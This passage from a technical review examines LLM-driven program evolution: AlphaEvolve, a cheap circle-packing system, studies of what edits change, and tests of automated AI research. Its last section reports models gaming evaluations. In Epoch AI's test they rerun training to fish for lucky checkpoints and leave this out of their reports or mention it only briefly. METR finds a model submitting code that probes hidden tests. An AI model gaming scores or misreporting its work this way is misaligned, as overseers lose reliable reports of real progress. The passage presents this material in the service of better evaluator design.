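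AlphaEvolve's starting program looked for such sums by gradient descent with Adam. The evaluator ran each edited program from several random starting points and scored it on the smallest number of pieces found and the share of starts that reached that number. In one example, 15 successive edits changed the optimizer, the starting values and the loss, and added noise to broaden the search. One evolved program found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting in 56 years.

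### Ten records for $28

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, asked how much of AlphaEvolve one could do without. Sander's system is about 400 lines of Python and runs on a home computer, with no evolutionary database and no islands. In each iteration, it calls Claude Fable 5.1 once with the best solver so far, a scoreboard and the last 12 ideas, and the model writes a complete new solver. If the new solver's total score is higher, it replaces the previous best. Otherwise the system discards it but keeps any record packing it found.

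The task is to place $N$ circles of any size in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Four equal circles in a 2 × 2 grid give a sum of 4 × 0.25 = 1, and 100 in a 10 × 10 grid give 100 × 0.05 = 5. Sander used twelve values of $N$: 26, 32 and ten between 101 and 114. The system beat the best known packings for those ten by 2.4 to 5.4 per cent, at a cost of $27.72 in model calls. Packomania, the public collection of these records, accepted the results.

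The log of the run gives a different impression of where the gains came from:

| Stage | Model cost so far | Sum of radii over all twelve targets |
|---|---|---|
| Old records | none | about 57.39 |
| Starting solver | $0 | 59.39 |
| After 5 iterations | $4.96 | 59.96 |
| After 14 iterations | $27.72 | 59.98 |

The starting solver, a standard numerical method run from many random starts, beat all ten records before the first model call. It accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. The model's edits added about 1 per cent to the starting solver's total, nearly all of it from the first $5 spent.

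The old records also seem to have been weak. The best possible total can't fall when $N$ goes up, because there is always a gap for one more tiny circle. Yet the old record for 101 circles, 5.164, was higher than those for 102, 103, 105 and 106. Adding tiny circles to the 101-circle packing would have beaten all four. The old record for 102 circles, 5.055, was only 0.014 higher than the total for a plain 10 × 10 grid with small circles in two of its gaps. For 26 and 32 circles, the system came within a millionth of the records but didn't beat them.

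The model did contribute useful ideas, such as starting from a hexagonal arrangement. But the experiment had no control. Running the starting solver repeatedly for the same total time and keeping its best packings would presumably have recovered some of the remaining gain. Sander also didn't compare the system with one that has a database and islands, so the run doesn't show whether those help.

### What the edits change

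*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 121 runs of four such systems, each with 100 iterations, on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types, and its labels mostly agreed with human labels.

The most common type of edit was hyper-parameter tuning, which changes constants in the code. Edits to a program's structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times as high as those of other edits. Edits that brought in an outside library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but that figure is doubtful because the model and the human labellers didn't agree well on this type, though they did on the others.

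In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the added lines were identical to lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted. Some of this repetition may be harmless, because short lines recur in any program, but the share rose during 118 of the 121 runs.

To measure how much of the progress came from tuning constants, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 intermediate programs from runs on mathematical problems and adjusted nothing else. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores to choose the next trial, with a limit of 24 evaluations. This improved 22 of the programs. They also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

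This suggests that language models spend much of a mathematical run on work that an ordinary numerical search does better. The models are still useful, because their edits had produced the programs that responded so well to tuning. It would be sensible to have the language model change the structure and a method like those in L2L set the constants. AlphaEvolve's matrix programs already do some of this, since they include ranges over which to vary the learning rate and the noise.

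Luck also affects the results. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 edits that had set a new best score and sent the same prompts to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, were almost never identical to the original, and typically reached 76 per cent of its score. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, but this percentage doesn't show how much of the gain was reproduced. If an edit raised the score from 0.95 to 1, a repeat that scores 0.76 is worse than the parent program. Such variation would be a reason to draw many samples and select among them, which even the simplest outer loop can do.

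The evidence is mixed on whether the more elaborate parts help. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its island-based system beat two open-source rivals, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with equal budgets. But Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (Yu and Yang, 2026), the search also rewrites the instructions that its coding agents follow. Both runs with evolving instructions reached nearly the same low error. Of the two runs that kept the initial instructions, one came close to that error and the other stalled. Instructions taken from the end of a successful run and kept fixed in a new search did no better, perhaps because they suited only the late stages of a search. Yu and Yang conclude that continuous adaptation is indispensable, but two runs per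 condition are too few to establish that.

### Experiments between evaluations

In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), each of three islands has an agent, a language model with tools, that keeps one conversation throughout the search. The agent can write and run up to ten experiments of its own before it submits a program to the evaluator. Peng and colleagues compared this system with a version without the experiments and with OpenEvolve, which makes one model call per program.

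One task was online bin packing. Items of size 20 to 100 arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of capacity 150 before the next arrives. The evolved program scores the bins that have room, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. The table gives the average percentage of bins used above a theoretical minimum, on a standard set of sequences that the search never used:

| Method | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
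|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| OpenEvolve | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The starting rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it and scores 5.8. A rule that FunSearch had found scores 5.3.

In one run, the agent began by measuring where Best Fit wastes space. Gaps of less than 20, which no item can fill, made up 58 per cent of the waste. The agent then estimated $U(L)$, the space that a bin with $L$ units left would eventually waste. Below 20 this is $L$ itself, and above 20 it is roughly 7 to 11. The new rule puts an item of size $s$ in the bin with the highest value of

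$$U(L) - U(L-s).$$

If $U = 9$ for all gaps above 20 and an item has size 35, a bin with 50 units left would keep a useless gap of 15 and score 9 − 15 = −6. A bin with 100 units left would keep a gap of 65 and score 0. The new rule therefore chooses the second bin, whereas Best Fit would choose the first. After some fine-tuning on sequences the agent had made up, its first submission cut the excess on the hidden evaluation set from 6.6 to 5.4 per cent.

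The experiments clearly helped, on this task and on a factory-scheduling task. Without them, AgenticEvolve did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve with any model, so the long conversation alone doesn't seem to add much, but five runs per condition could miss a moderate difference. All three versions had an archive and islands, so the study doesn't test those. The experiments also cost money. With GLM, AgenticEvolve cost $4.48 per run on bin packing and OpenEvolve $0.69, and at equal cost their results were about the same. With DeepSeek, AgenticEvolve got better results and cost less.

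### From one problem to unseen tasks

Most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, such as a circle packing, are useful even if the program that found them never works again. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems and improved on the best known constructions for about 20 per cent of them. For many of the problems, each evolved program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. Some programs were good at making early progress, while others were good only at refining a nearly finished construction. By the earlier distinctions, this isn't learning to learn in the strict sense, even when the inner loop contains an optimizer, because the program is only a means to one solution.

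Peng and colleagues rightly tested the bin-packing rule on new sequences, since it has to work on them, but nothing in that inner loop learns. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine an inner loop that learns with a test on unseen tasks. Their software, DiscoGen, generates problems in which an agent has to write part of a machine-learning algorithm. The inner loop uses the algorithm to train a model on one dataset, and the outer loop, which they call the "meta-loop", revises the code. In one example, the agent writes the loss and the network for a reinforcement learner. It can experiment on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the final test uses a different robot task and a survival game.

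For an area of machine learning with $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the underlying code, the number of possible tasks is

$$N = 2\cdot 3\cdot b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1).$$

The factors 2 and 3 are the numbers of ways to start and to score a task, and $2^m-1$ is the number of ways to choose which parts to rewrite. Each dataset can be used for meta-training, used for meta-testing or left out, which gives $3^d$ combinations, and the other terms remove the combinations with no training or no test data. Language modelling has three parts, four datasets and two versions, which gives 6 × 2 × 7 × 50 = 4,200 tasks. The total for all areas is about 99 billion, but 98 per cent of these tasks come from multi-agent reinforcement learning. The total is therefore a poor measure of variety, and Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling evenly across areas.

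They tested three language models on a fixed selection of tasks, along with standard human-designed code. The scores are Elo ratings, which come from pairwise comparisons, as in chess:

| Algorithm's source | Valid solutions | Rating, meta-training | Rating, meta-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard code | not applicable | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 66% | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 52% | 948 | 928 |
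| GPT-OSS 120B | 52% | 892 | 931 |

The standard code won overall, although the agents could have written it themselves. Its ratings correspond to beating DeepSeek's programs in about 64 per cent of comparisons on the meta-training datasets and 70 per cent on the unseen ones. Goldie and colleagues see signs of overfitting to the meta-training data. The ratings of two models fit this, but the rating of GPT-OSS moved the other way. The failed programs are clearer evidence, because many hard-coded the data dimensions of the meta-training sets and failed on data with other dimensions. All three models are well behind the current best, so the ranking against human code may be out of date.

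Goldie and colleagues also added a third loop, in which another model revised the agent's instructions 30 times. On new tasks from familiar areas, the agent's meta-test rating was 965 when all 30 revisions used the same task and 1067 when they used 30 different tasks. In areas left out of the tuning, the rating rose from 983 to 1024, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. These results roughly fit Thrun's definition of learning to learn, which requires performance to improve with the number of tasks.

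### Inventing a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to invent a method for further training a language model and beat a strong existing method with it. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen it.

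On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the part that counted as a legitimate improvement achieved 15 per cent. Even that part seems to have been copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in their training data still didn't fully solve the task, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of.

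The test covers only one invention, and a published success is a demanding standard because most ideas that human researchers try also fail. The result is still good evidence that raising a score by editing code is easier than inventing a method good enough to justify the score.

### When a higher score isn't progress

Searching over text gives the outer loop far more ways to raise the score than its designer had in mind. In the parabola example, the best possible `step` function is

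```python
def step(x, slope):
    return 0
```

Both parabolas have their lowest point at 0, so this program has no loss on either task, even though it ignores the slope. A search over $\alpha$ could not have found it. Moving the lowest points to random places would expose the flaw. Novikov and colleagues say that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid a language model's incorrect suggestions, but this is true only to the extent that the evaluator tests everything that matters.

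In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated almost identical training runs when they couldn't make real progress, and kept the best results. The best of many such runs looks better by luck alone, as with the noisy scores on the Heidelberg chip. The models acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye excluded these gains, but they had to read the records of the work to find them.

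METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, found more direct exploitation when it gave Sol a set of software tasks. Some of the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In an evolutionary search, a program that cheated this way could do further damage, because a high score would make it a parent for later programs.

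The simplest remedy is a complete check, which is practical for packings because they are easy to verify. Sander's verifier shares no code with the solver, recalculates the sum of radii and rejects any overlap, however small. When a complete check is impossible, the evaluator needs tests that are hard to anticipate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data, which cut one core operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. The evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. For a second encryption scheme, it used a hidden test set. A programmer still reviews the winning code because nobody can automatically check that the old and new versions always agree.

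An evaluator can also leak information through error messages, since a program could be written to crash and put statistics about the hidden data into the message. Peng and colleagues therefore limited the feedback to the scores and, after a failure, the type of error and its location. They introduced this rule only after the bin-packing and scheduling runs, but an audit of those runs found no access to the hidden data. DiscoGen restores any files the agent wasn't supposed to change, and creates the code for the final test only after the agent has finished.

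Sometimes the evaluator is too uninformative to guide the search. Designing a fitness function by hand for the simulated ants took repeated trials, and the mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) needed many months to find the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) had language models write the evaluator too. Their programs control robots in long tasks, where an early program almost never succeeds. Language models proposed evaluators that give partial credit, and a vote among model judgments picked the best. The evaluator then stayed fixed while the programs evolved. Sygkounas and colleagues recorded the true success rate but didn't use it in the search for programs, so they could have spotted a program that only exploited the evaluator. They also tested the final programs with new arrangements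 of objects and in new rooms.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested four systems on contest problems. The systems searched using public scores, and the researchers later rescored the best programs on the contest's private tests. This separate test showed that two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's search gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.
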